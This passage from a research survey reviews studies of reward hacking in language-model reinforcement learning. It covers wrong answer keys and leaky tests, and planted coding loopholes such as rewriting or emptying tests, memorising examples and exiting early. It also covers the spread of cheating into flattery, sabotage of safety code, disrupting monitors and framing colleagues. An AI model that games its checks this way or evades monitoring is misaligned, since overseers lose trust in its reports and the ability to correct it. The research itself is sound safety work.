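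However, with all keys wrong, the training reward averaged about two and a half times its level with clean data, because the keys were answers the model already tended to give. The model's responses became less varied and up to 24% shorter. Given several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model earns reward for its existing mistakes and explores less.

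Zhu and Kang found that five alternatives to ordinary GRPO did not help when half the answer keys were wrong. None gained more than 2 points on every benchmark. One alternative corrects the reward using the keys' error rates, but it did not help even with the true rates. Such corrections suit random errors, whereas each of these wrong keys marked one particular wrong answer as correct.

They also tested human errors in BIRD, a set of tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query. Of 600 sampled tasks, 372 (62%) needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters had 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy when trained on the original versions than when trained on the corrected ones. Wrong references can therefore harm large models too, at least when most tasks contain errors.

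### Why wrong keys did more harm than leaky tests

Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a problem. Two are right, three contain the same common mistake, and three are wrong in other ways. A leaky checker accepts the common mistake as well as the right answer, while a wrong key accepts only the mistake. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Answer | Sound checker | Leaky checker | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
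| The two right answers | +1.73 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| The three with the common mistake | −0.58 | +0.77 | +1.29 |
| The three other wrong answers | −0.58 | −1.29 | −0.77 |

Training with the leaky checker still makes the right answer more likely, and solving the problem honestly still earns full reward, whereas training with the wrong key makes the right answer less likely. On this problem, Youden's index is +0.5 for the leaky checker and −0.5 for the wrong key. The average over all problems can be positive even when the index is negative on some of them.

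The amount of error also differs. Roughly 15% of rewarded programs in the Qwen coding runs failed the extra tests, but only about half of those were wrong, so about 7% of rewards went to wrong code. The closest match in error rate is the result with 10% wrong keys, a loss of 1.5 points, which is much nearer to 0.20 than to 9.8. The models, tasks and possible gains are too different to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the kind of error.

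The effect of a wrong answer key also depends on where the wrong answer came from. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes active wrong labels, which the policy can produce, from inactive ones, which it cannot. The policy learns nothing from an inactive label, because every answer it gives scores 0. An active label rewards a mistake. Keys taken from the policy's own errors are almost always active, because the policy has already produced those answers.

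*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) altered answer keys at random, for example by adding a small number or changing the sign. Training still worked well with 60% of the keys altered, but with 90% altered it did worse than training on a single problem with a correct answer.

Random keys are not always the milder kind. When Zhu and Kang replaced every key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell to between 6.7% and 27.8% below the untrained model's. Almost no correct rewards remained to outweigh the occasional accidental match.

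Gupta and Joshi classify both the leaky tests and the wrong keys as errors that a policy cannot exploit. This is doubtful for the wrong keys, since the policy earned far more reward from them than from correct ones. However, each wrong answer earns reward on only one problem, so the policy has no single output, like the colon, that it can repeat on every problem. The shorter, less varied reasoning behind the answers can carry over to other problems, which may be why accuracy declined steadily instead of collapsing.

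### Which tasks to check

When errors are confined to some tasks, checking can focus on those tasks. In the Qwen runs, Zhang found that 18 of the 250 test suites (7%) accounted for about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. Repairing those 18 suites could therefore remove about half of the suspect rewards, but Zhang did not repair them and train again. Some of the 18 also have high counts because their extra tests are faulty.

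The audit needs only 16 programs per task, but it also needs a stricter check to compare with the original tests. A developer who already had reliable extra tests for every task could use them as the reward instead. The audit is more useful when the stricter check is expensive, such as a review by a programmer, because it shows which suites need further work. Its results partly carry over between models, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75 between the three small models. It can miss rare errors, and programs written during training later revealed errors in 74 tasks that had looked clean.

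Careless repairs to a test suite replace one error with another. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote rejected the project's own fix. A language-model judge classed seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. The audit's first version had claimed nine repairs out of 11, and Gupta and Joshi still cite that figure. A more reliable rule is to keep a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Under this rule, Rajan obtained tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

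Checking that the tests accept the reference fix is still a weak safeguard, because they may reject other correct solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a task on which new tests reduced the share of wrong solutions accepted from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also reduced the share of correct solutions accepted from 100% to 80.52%. Youden's index falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78, so the new tests would be no improvement if the errors were random. They may still be worthwhile if the policy keeps producing the wrong programs that the old tests accepted.

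The case for choosing carefully is stronger when most tasks have no trusted answer. A model can then train on labels it generates itself, for example by treating its most common answer as the key. When that answer is wrong, the label is the model's own mistake, as in the experiment by Zhu and Kang. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run, in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the proxy reward kept rising.

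Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, combined such labels with a limited number of true ones. Before obtaining a true label, their method estimates which problems would benefit most from one. Gupta and Joshi report that true labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the method chose the problems, but not when they were chosen at random.

Labelling the problems with wrong answers can correct many more errors than labelling at random. Suppose the most common answer is wrong on 26 of 100 problems, about the rate one study found on MATH-500. Twenty labels placed at random would correct about five of these answers and leave 21 wrong. If every label went to a problem with a wrong answer, only six would remain. No real method can choose that well without already knowing the answers, but random labelling uses about three-quarters of the labels on problems where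 the model was already right.

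## Coding environments with planted loopholes

When a test suite has a natural gap, researchers must work out afterwards which accepted programs are wrong. Zhang classified thousands of programs, and Rajan relied on a reviewing model for many verdicts. Planting a loophole avoids this work. The experimenters train the policy on a reward with a known flaw, keep a complete test suite out of that reward, and compare the scores from both at every step.

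Planted loopholes usually affect more tasks than natural ones, because most can be exploited with the same trick on every task. They are also easier to find than a flaw in a carefully protected system. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let models rewrite the code that tests them, and acknowledge that removing this permission would usually be simpler than their proposed remedy. Such experiments provide evidence about how exploitation develops, but not about how common loopholes are.

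### Cheating that stops and then returns

Wu and Tang used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini with 4 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. The tasks were medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing all its tests. The models could replace the tests, although the prompt contained no hint of this.

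From the first step, both models tried to replace the tests. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote real tests that their own programs could not pass. After about ten steps they mostly stopped doing this and tried to solve the problems, but they seldom succeeded. From about step 25 they went back to replacing the tests, now with ones that checked nothing, and this behaviour soon dominated. The same sequence occurred with five random seeds for both models.

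Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts taught the models what a passing answer looks like. Alternatively, training may have reinforced a few empty tests that appeared by chance. The behaviour alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Two results give better evidence about why the cheating returned. With easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never went back to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct programs could influence each training step, trying limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. This test is more direct because it reduced the reinforcement of honest work without making the loophole easier to use.

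GRPO probably adds to the effect of scarcity. A correct program and a successful cheat both earn 3.5 points. But a cheat gets a larger advantage on hard problems, as with the language-model judges, because it may be the only success in its group.

### Two loopholes in 325 training runs

A developer who knew when cheating would take over could stop training earlier or choose different settings. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict this before training starts. They recorded 325 GRPO runs with two Qwen3 models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, on about a thousand medium and hard LeetCode problems. The reward for each response was

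*0.5 × [the program compiles] + 3 × [it passes the real tests or a weaker check]*

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. In 305 runs, the weaker check accepted a program that passed tests the policy had written itself. In the other 20, it ran only the examples printed in the prompt, so the policy could earn full reward by memorising their answers. The prompts in those 20 runs asked for minimal code that passed the examples, which comes close to inviting the cheat.

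Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. Their hack label doesn't exactly match wrong acceptances. With the self-written tests, it includes failed attempts to cheat and correct programs whose tests were too weak. With the printed examples, a response counts as a hack only if it passes every example and fails every hidden test. A wrong program that passes the examples and a few hidden tests earns the same reward but doesn't count. Onset therefore marks a change in behaviour, and the loss of true reward at that point can vary.

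In the runs with printed examples, ordinary faulty programs that happened to pass were fairly common at first, while programs with memorised answers were much rarer. The memorised answers eventually dominated, probably because memorising the examples works on every problem, whereas an ordinary bug, like those in Zhang's experiment, rarely earns reward on more than one.

### Why the initial hacking rate is a poor guide

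Deng and colleagues found that a policy that cheats more often before training can take considerably longer to reach onset than one that cheats less often. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different steps when they changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of responses per problem. Onset tended to come earlier with more responses per problem. If one response in 500 is a cheat, a group of 16 responses has about a 3% chance of containing at least one cheat and a group of 64 about 12%, so cheats appear sooner in training with larger groups.

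Two differences may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiments in which Lyu and colleagues predicted the first exploited flaw from the starting policy. First, their measure, exposure, counts only responses that earn a reward. The initial hacking rate in the runs with self-written tests also counts attempts that earn nothing, and Wu and Tang's models made many such attempts at the start. Second, Lyu and colleagues kept the training settings the same across runs, so differences in settings could not obscure the effect of the starting policy.

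### A simulator that follows each problem

Deng and colleagues' simulator stores the probabilities that the policy's response to each problem is correct, a hack, or neither, and does not run a language model. The starting values come from sampling the untrained policy, 1,024 times per problem in the runs with self-written tests.

At each simulated step, the program samples responses to the scheduled problems according to each response's probability. It then normalises the rewards within each problem, much as GRPO does, and adjusts the odds of correct and hacked responses on every problem, including those not in the batch. One part of the adjustment strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made, and another adds new ones. The program estimates from real runs how strongly success on one problem affects behaviour on another. Because the sampling is random, repeating the simulation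 gives a range of possible onsets.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same settings. They then predicted onset for the larger model under eight settings and compared the predictions with ten real runs for each setting. As a benchmark, they used five of the real runs to predict the median onset of the other five, and averaged over 100 such splits.

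| Setting for the larger model | Simulator's error | Error when predicting from five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Another random order | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Most often hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most often hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| 32 responses per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 responses per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
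| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **11.3%** | **23.5%** |

The zeros in the second-to-last row probably mean that no run reached onset, since Deng and colleagues assign such runs the final training step. Without that row, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The large errors in the right-hand column come from chance differences between runs with identical settings, so even five full training runs only roughly predict the next five.

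The simulator did less well at predicting early onsets, which matter most to a cautious developer. It scored 7.9% on predicting the earliest fifth of runs, barely better than the 8.3% from real runs (lower is better). It also works only for problems that appeared in the runs it was fitted to, and it needs a reliable detector to label the hacks in those runs. However, it requires fairly little computing time. The ten small runs took about 133 hours of graphics-processor time, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49.

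### Easy problems first, cheating sooner

Training often starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones. Deng and colleagues found that policies started exploiting the loophole earlier with this order than with many alternatives. They suggest that this is because the hard problems come at the end, when the policy has already found a cheat and writes few correct programs that could compete with it. Wu and Tang's result with easier problems is compatible with this explanation. Easy problems protect against cheating by letting the policy earn reward for correct programs, but an easy-first order uses them up early.

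Deng and colleagues also designed new orderings by hand and used the simulator to pick four promising ones. In real training, with the loophole still in place, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with these four than with four standard orderings of the same problems. The policies also solved 4.7% more problems honestly, in relative terms, but this was measured just before onset, so policies with a later onset had had more time to learn.

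The simulator can also rank problems by how much a hack on one increases hacking on the others. In the runs with printed examples, the programs written for the three highest-ranked problems were all shortcuts instead of real solutions, including one that returned memorised answers. Deng and colleagues state that training runs confirmed the value of identifying such problems, but the runs they describe changed only the order of the problems. They report no runs that left out the highest-ranked problems, so it remains unclear whether removing them would delay hacking.

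### Closing two loopholes out of three

When developers discover an exploit, they usually try to block it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested what happens if other exploits remain. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on 3,200 competition problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite that allowed three kinds of exploit: defeating the comparison between the program's output and the expected result, ending the run early, and changing how the test software was set up.

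A response counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete test suite but less than 10% of the complete one. The pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 0.86. Hacks reached a sustained 25% of responses at about step 164.

Around step 180, when about 40% of responses were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards.

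| Reward after step 180 | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Only the comparison exploits still work | 61% after 60 steps |
| Only the exploits of the test set-up still work | 54% after 60 steps |
| Only the early-exit exploits still work | 49% after 60 steps |
| The complete test suite | 6% after 20 steps, then 3% |
| Random rewards | 4% to 7% |

When two of the three exploit families were blocked, 85% to 91% of hacks used the remaining one. In all three cases, hacking also rose above its level at the time of the block.

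Penalising an exploit can have a similar effect to blocking it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both its solution and the code that checked it. It could cheat by making the check trivial, removing one of the rules or substituting an easier puzzle. Its hacking rate after preliminary fine-tuning was 4.7%. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that cheating examples need to make up only about 1% of fine-tuning data for the behaviour to resurface during reinforcement learning.

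Ward and colleagues used a detector that recognised only trivial checks. When they penalised the responses it flagged, the model stopped writing trivial checks but learned to remove a rule in about 26% of its responses. The detector did not flag these removals, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no cheating.

Their alternative, gradient routing, uses the detector without changing the reward. They add two small sets of parameters to the model, and both are active while it answers the game during training. Unflagged responses update both sets, but flagged responses update only the set that they delete after training. Evading the detector earns the model no extra reward, so training doesn't favour exploits that the detector misses.

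Before the deletion, the model made the check trivial in up to 38% of responses. Afterwards, its overall hacking rate was 1.6%. It also solved 79.2% of puzzles in a version without loopholes, up from 60.2% before reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues think the undetected exploits never spread because the model was already earning full reward from the detected one.

The method depends on the flagged exploits having enough in common with the unflagged ones. In a small addition task, the reward function wrongly rewarded words such as "indeed" and "actually". When the detector was switched to recognise different words from this set, the hacking rate was still about 60% after the deletion. In several other small tasks, gradient routing removed the hacking but taught the intended skill less well than a penalty did.

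### What remains after training on the true reward

In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, 80 training steps with the complete test suite reduced hacking to 3% of responses. When they restored the original flawed reward, hacking rose to 25% in 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to reach that level from the start of training.

Beigi and colleagues attribute this to an ability that training on the flawed reward had strengthened. They measured it by asking the model whether each of a fixed set of solutions was correct, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how a wrong solution might pass. Two other language models graded the answers. The combined score, which is the share of known hacks for which all three answers were good, stayed at about 0.73 during the 80 steps of honest training, even though the model had almost stopped cheating.

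A simpler possible explanation for the quick return is that, at a hacking rate of 3%, training still has plenty of cheats to reinforce as soon as they earn reward again, while a model that has never used an exploit must first find it. The experiment didn't test whether hacking would return as quickly from a much lower rate, or whether more than 80 steps of honest training would slow the return.

The score gave information that the hacking rate alone did not. The ability to judge correctness rose first, at about step 27, followed by the ability to predict acceptance at step 47 and to explain exploits at step 103. The combined score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Models with high scores that cheated in under 5% of responses were cheating in 37% of responses 20 steps later, compared with 25% for models with low scores that had already been cheating in 15% to 30% of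 responses.

Models that can explain an exploit don't always use it. An 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest score, 0.82, but its hacking rate was 48%, well below the larger Qwen model's 65%. Random rewards lowered the score to about 0.15, while honest training did not lower it. Beigi and colleagues conclude that only an inconsistent reward removes the ability to explain exploits, but random rewards may also have made the model worse at answering questions in general.

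### How easily a policy can use the loophole

In the same environment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a hacking rate of only 8%, compared with 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion. The model size needed for hacking probably depends on the exploits, since each of these required some knowledge of how tests work. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted an easier loophole by accepting any program that contained one common keyword. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model exploited it and stopped writing out its reasoning altogether.

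Wang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of a single loophole. They included the correct answer in each mathematics prompt, either directly or as a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. A 7-billion-parameter model earned nearly full reward within a few training steps when the answer was given directly. It took longer with each operation added to the calculation, but reached nearly the same reward in every version. Making a loophole harder to use may therefore only delay exploitation if training continues long enough.

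### Loopholes on half the tasks

In all these environments, the exploits worked on every task. Ward and colleagues also built six small environments in which half of the prompts had no loophole, and trained a 135-million-parameter model on them. In one, the model answers questions about objects and earns 1 point for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it also wrongly earns 0.1 points for each word such as "actually", so the type of question shows which prompts have the loophole.

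High hacking rates in this task don't show that the policy recognised those prompts. Adding "actually" to an answer doesn't lower the reward on the other questions, so a policy could use the word everywhere and earn just as much. A policy needs to tell the prompts apart only when cheating replaces honest work, as in a task where the model had to sort a list of numbers. On some prompts, copying the list unsorted also earned reward. The other prompts contained an explicit instruction to reply with only the sorted list.

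Ward and colleagues replaced that instruction with a subtler cue. They put the largest number first in every list without the loophole. The policy failed to distinguish the two groups of prompts, so it copied the lists in both and did not learn to sort. Perfect sorting would have earned full reward on every prompt, but the model started out sorting badly, while copying immediately earned high reward on half of the prompts. This matches the earlier calculation with a hundred tasks, in which a policy that rarely succeeds honestly and cannot recognise the faulty tasks cheats on all of them.

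The policy could keep learning the game when a clear cue marked the prompts without loopholes. In a second version of Countdown, half of the prompts stated that the model could not change the check, and the reward enforced this. When all prompts had loopholes, two of three runs without any remedy collapsed, and the policies solved far fewer loophole-free puzzles than before training. With loopholes on only half of the prompts, training without a remedy taught the game about as well as any other method. Ward and colleagues explain that the policy could learn honestly on the protected prompts while cheating on the others. For this comparison, they report hacking rates only on prompts with loopholes, so the evidence that the policy distinguished the two kinds of prompt is indirect.

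Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems in which about 25%, all from one source, contained a leaked answer. To detect cheating, they cut the model's reasoning short at various points and made it answer immediately. A response that relies on the leaked answer can earn the reward after very little reasoning, while one that solves the problem usually needs most of its reasoning. Once the model had begun to cheat, its responses separated into two groups by how early they could earn the reward. Another language model compared the groups and correctly identified the leak.

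### The share of tasks with a loophole

No published experiment seems to vary the share of tasks with a loophole over several values while keeping everything else the same. The two versions of Countdown come closest, with shares of 100% and 50%, but the wording of the protected prompts also changed. Wang and colleagues also planted a loophole in 50% of their problems, but it accepted any negative number as an answer. Comparing it with the leaked answers in 25% of problems would therefore not separate the effect of the share from the effect of the type of loophole.

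Such an experiment could test a prediction from GRPO's formula. Suppose the policy still rarely uses a trick that always earns full reward on tasks with the loophole and never on the others. Suppose also that honest attempts succeed equally often on every task. The table shows the trick's average advantage in large groups if the policy uses it equally often on all tasks.

| Share of tasks with the loophole | Honest attempts succeed 20% of the time | Honest attempts succeed 60% of the time |
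|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.25 | −1.02 |
| 25% | +0.13 | −0.71 |
| 50% | +0.75 | −0.20 |
| 100% | +2.00 | +0.82 |

On average, the trick earns more reward than an honest attempt exactly when the share of tasks with the loophole exceeds the honest success rate. A policy that cannot recognise the affected tasks should therefore switch abruptly from ignoring the trick to learning it as that share grows. On harder tasks, the switch should happen at a lower share.

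If the policy can recognise the affected tasks, there should be no such threshold. The trick has the advantage shown in the bottom row on those tasks, however few there are, and a smaller share only means that the policy encounters them less often. If onset still varied inversely with exposure, as Lyu and colleagues found for judges, reducing the share from 100% to 25% would make onset take about four times as long but would not prevent it.

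## Whether exploitation spreads to tasks where the reward is sound

If a policy trains on some tasks with a faulty reward and others with a sound one, a trick that exploits the faulty reward earns nothing where the reward is sound. Training can therefore confine the trick to the tasks where it works. But training doesn't correct the policy on tasks outside the training set, so a coding model that has learned to overwrite its tests might keep doing so on similar tasks. It might also try other tricks on unfamiliar tasks, or misbehave in ways that earn no reward, such as sabotaging its users' work.

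Most studies of whether exploitation spreads use new tasks that also have loopholes, because cheating is easy to recognise there. Their results show whether a policy will exploit another faulty reward, but provide less evidence about its behaviour on tasks where only honest work succeeds.

### From flattery to other multiple-choice questions

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with GPT-3.5 Turbo and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the four training sets, the highest-scoring answer was one the designers did not want, such as one that agreed with the user's stated opinion. The four test sets offered different and more serious opportunities to exploit the reward, including one set about selecting code and one about an email assistant.

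In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to every question and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one that scored highest. On average across the test sets, it then gave the unwanted answer 2.6 times as often as before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 for code selection.

Some of this increase may come from fine-tuning itself. In most of the researchers' other experiments, training on honest and harmless answers also made the model hack more often. Training on examples of hacking raised the rate to between 1.3 and 2 times that of the best such baseline. Similarity to the training data also mattered. When the researchers trained the model only on flattering answers, hacking rose on every set except code selection and the email assistant, which seemed the least like flattery.

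Five of the sets also had versions in which the honest answer scored highest. Models trained on hacking examples did worse on these, on average, than models trained on honest ones, so the habit of hacking could lower their reward even where the reward was sound. The difference varied between experiments and sometimes reversed.

### A few cheating examples in the fine-tuning data

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on answers from a stronger one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to cheat from these answers. It used the same number game as Ward and colleagues, with the puzzle and its solution in one file and the code that checks the solution in another. The policy can edit both files, so it can cheat by rewriting the check or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

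They first trained eight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game. The researchers then collected answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini had written unprompted when it could not find a solution.

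Models fine-tuned on this set still almost never cheated. But after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. The cheating rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

The exposure formula of Lyu and colleagues suggests why so few examples can be enough. Each training step used 256 responses, eight to each of 32 problems. If a fine-tuned model cheated as often as its examples did, about three responses per step would earn reward by cheating. In the experiments with judges, exploitation at that exposure began after roughly 90 steps, and the susceptible models here learned to cheat within 100. The formula comes from a different task, so the match may be partly luck.

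Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in a set of 2,000 examples and repeated the reinforcement learning with three smaller models.

| Model | Cheating rate with 5% cheats in the examples | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45% to 52% |

For Llama, a higher share of cheats among the examples only made the cheating start sooner. The share seems to matter more than the number of cheats. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after 100 among 2,000.

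Honest examples may also protect a model. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only 19% when it was first trained on the set with 5% cheats. The other 95% of the examples may have taught it to solve more of the puzzles, which would make cheating less worthwhile. When the researchers removed every cheat from the large set before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, it hardly ever cheated during reinforcement learning. It also solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

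### Other tricks on other programming problems

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model checked the programs that passed the visible tests, looking for values copied from those tests or constants returned in place of a calculation.

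After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the number game, the share of passing programs that were cheats of this kind rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. On harder problems from LeetCode, the trained models' rates were 10% and 14%. In the number game, Qwen2.5-7B had almost always rewritten the check, whereas on HumanEval the models built the expected answers into their programs. The tendency to cheat therefore extended beyond the particular trick that earned reward in training.

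However, the test setup strongly encouraged cheating. The researchers used the same two-file layout as in training and told the model that only passing the test would earn a reward. They also did not report HumanEval results for a model trained on the number game without any cheats. Penalising cheating during training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate of cheating on HumanEval from 38% to as little as 15%, which is the best evidence that cheating in training caused the change.

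EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that the wording of a test prompt can affect whether exploitation appears to spread. The researchers fine-tuned models on some exploits from a collection of 26 types and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models became more likely to use the exploits they had not seen. Qwen 3 models showed a clear increase only when the prompt asked them to hack. They had apparently become better at cheating on request, so a test with such a prompt could overstate how likely they are to cheat unasked.

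Cheating can also spread between code and conversation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a model trained to game a coding reward gave flattering answers 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although its training had not rewarded flattery. A model trained to exploit a reward for flattery cheated on code 28.3% of the time, up from 4.2%. The experimenters had trained this model specifically as a "Hacker", so cheating might spread less under ordinary training.

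### Coding tasks that only a cheat can pass

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues. It alters the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the instructions, so no correct program can pass. The prompt discourages cheating by telling the model to stop and report any flawed tests instead of working around them.

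The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps on coding tasks with many kinds of loophole. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on altered problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, but rose only slightly on altered bug reports from SWE-bench.

Another experiment tested whether a model would resist if it had first learned a set of principles, including never to game an evaluation. The model learned them from synthetic documents, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked each answer against the principles. One version had to follow the principles because its constitution assigned them, and another learned a reason for each.

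Both versions still learned to cheat when trained on the tasks with loopholes. On the altered LiveCodeBench problems, the version with assigned rules cheated 52% of the time and the version with reasons 13%, but results varied too much between repeated runs for this difference to be good evidence that reasons help. After the same number of training steps on bug-fixing tasks with protected tests, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%, so the loopholes caused most of the cheating, not coding practice in general.

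The principles had more effect on tasks unlike those in training. Khursheed and colleagues measured this with *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of 1,073 tasks by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), only 100 of which involve code. Each task's prompt states a measure that is easy to game, such as scoring a thank-you note by how many phrases like "grateful" it contains. After the same training on the coding loopholes, the models with principles gamed these measures about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did.

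In another experiment, about a quarter of the model's text in each training step answered questions about the principles, and the judge rewarded answers that followed them. This did not reduce cheating on ImpossibleBench. On *School of Reward Hacks*, the two versions gamed the measure 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both when the extra questions were ordinary conversation. Rewarding honest conduct in conversation therefore reduced gaming in other conversations but did not reduce cheating in code.

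Khursheed and colleagues also ran the original problems with unaltered tests, which a correct program can pass. Training on the loopholes raised the pass rate on LiveCodeBench and lowered it on SWE-bench. So a policy can learn to cheat without getting worse at every ordinary task. But the pass rate would also count programs that pass by special-casing the original tests.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

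The most worrying claim is about misconduct unrelated to scores. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The term comes from experiments by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious advice on other subjects.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, using coding environments from the company's own training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the design and reproduce it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The model first learns about the loopholes, either from the prompt or from synthetic documents it is trained on before reinforcement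 learning. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for passing coding tests that it can defeat, for example by ending the program early or by returning an object that compares as equal to anything.

Six evaluations measure the spread, including tests of whether the model disrupts a system that monitors it, frames a colleague, helps malicious users, or pretends to share its developers' aims. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL-only setting* (Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the Anthropic models showed strong and consistent misconduct across all the evaluations. Some also sabotaged code for safety research.

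Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got a weaker and less consistent result. They trained four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families on competition programming problems. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, but only the two Olmo models did with documents alone. The highest average misconduct rate in the documents-only runs was 12.8%, from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Framing a colleague, which this model did in 65% of trials, accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points, so its misconduct was far from general.

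They also ran the same training with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model, with 32 billion parameters, showed clearly more misconduct when it had been able to cheat in training. The difference was less certain for the smaller model, because training without loopholes also slightly increased its misconduct.

Yudelson and colleagues found almost no misconduct of this kind. They built the varied coding tasks that Khursheed and colleagues later used, and trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on them without documents or prompts that described any loophole. Both models came to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both also cheated more on ImpossibleBench, *School of Reward Hacks* and a chess task. But their scores on the six evaluations from the Anthropic study stayed close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, which it had also done before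 training.

The cheating spread unevenly. In a maze task, the models could search the computer's files for the reward function and exploit it. They rarely looked, but they did exploit it the few times they found it. Yudelson and colleagues think the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, but not a general drive to obtain reward.

### How the framing of cheating changed the spread

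MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, models still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. One explanation is that models already associate cheating with being untrustworthy, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens other untrustworthy behaviour. If the prompt allows the cheat, the model can use it without acting against anyone's wishes.

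In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) confirmed that a prompt permitting reward hacking prevented a model from becoming strongly misaligned when it learned to hack through reinforcement learning. In the same setting, adding documents that described hacking as acceptable to the model's earlier training did not prevent this, although the model then spoke favourably of hacking and approved more of its own hacks.

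Golechha and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit. They trained the smaller Olmo model with six different prompts, and it disrupted the monitor and framed a colleague most often with prompts that allowed or requested hacking. They ran each prompt only once and used a KL penalty, which their other experiments suggested may reduce misconduct, so this is weak evidence against the original finding.

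A permissive prompt can also confine cheating to prompts that permit it. Khalifa and colleagues told two models during training that they could override the check, and both cheated in nearly every response. When the prompt left out that sentence, they almost never cheated. However, the researchers tracked honest performance in only one of the models, and its honest solutions became rarer early in training and only partly recovered.

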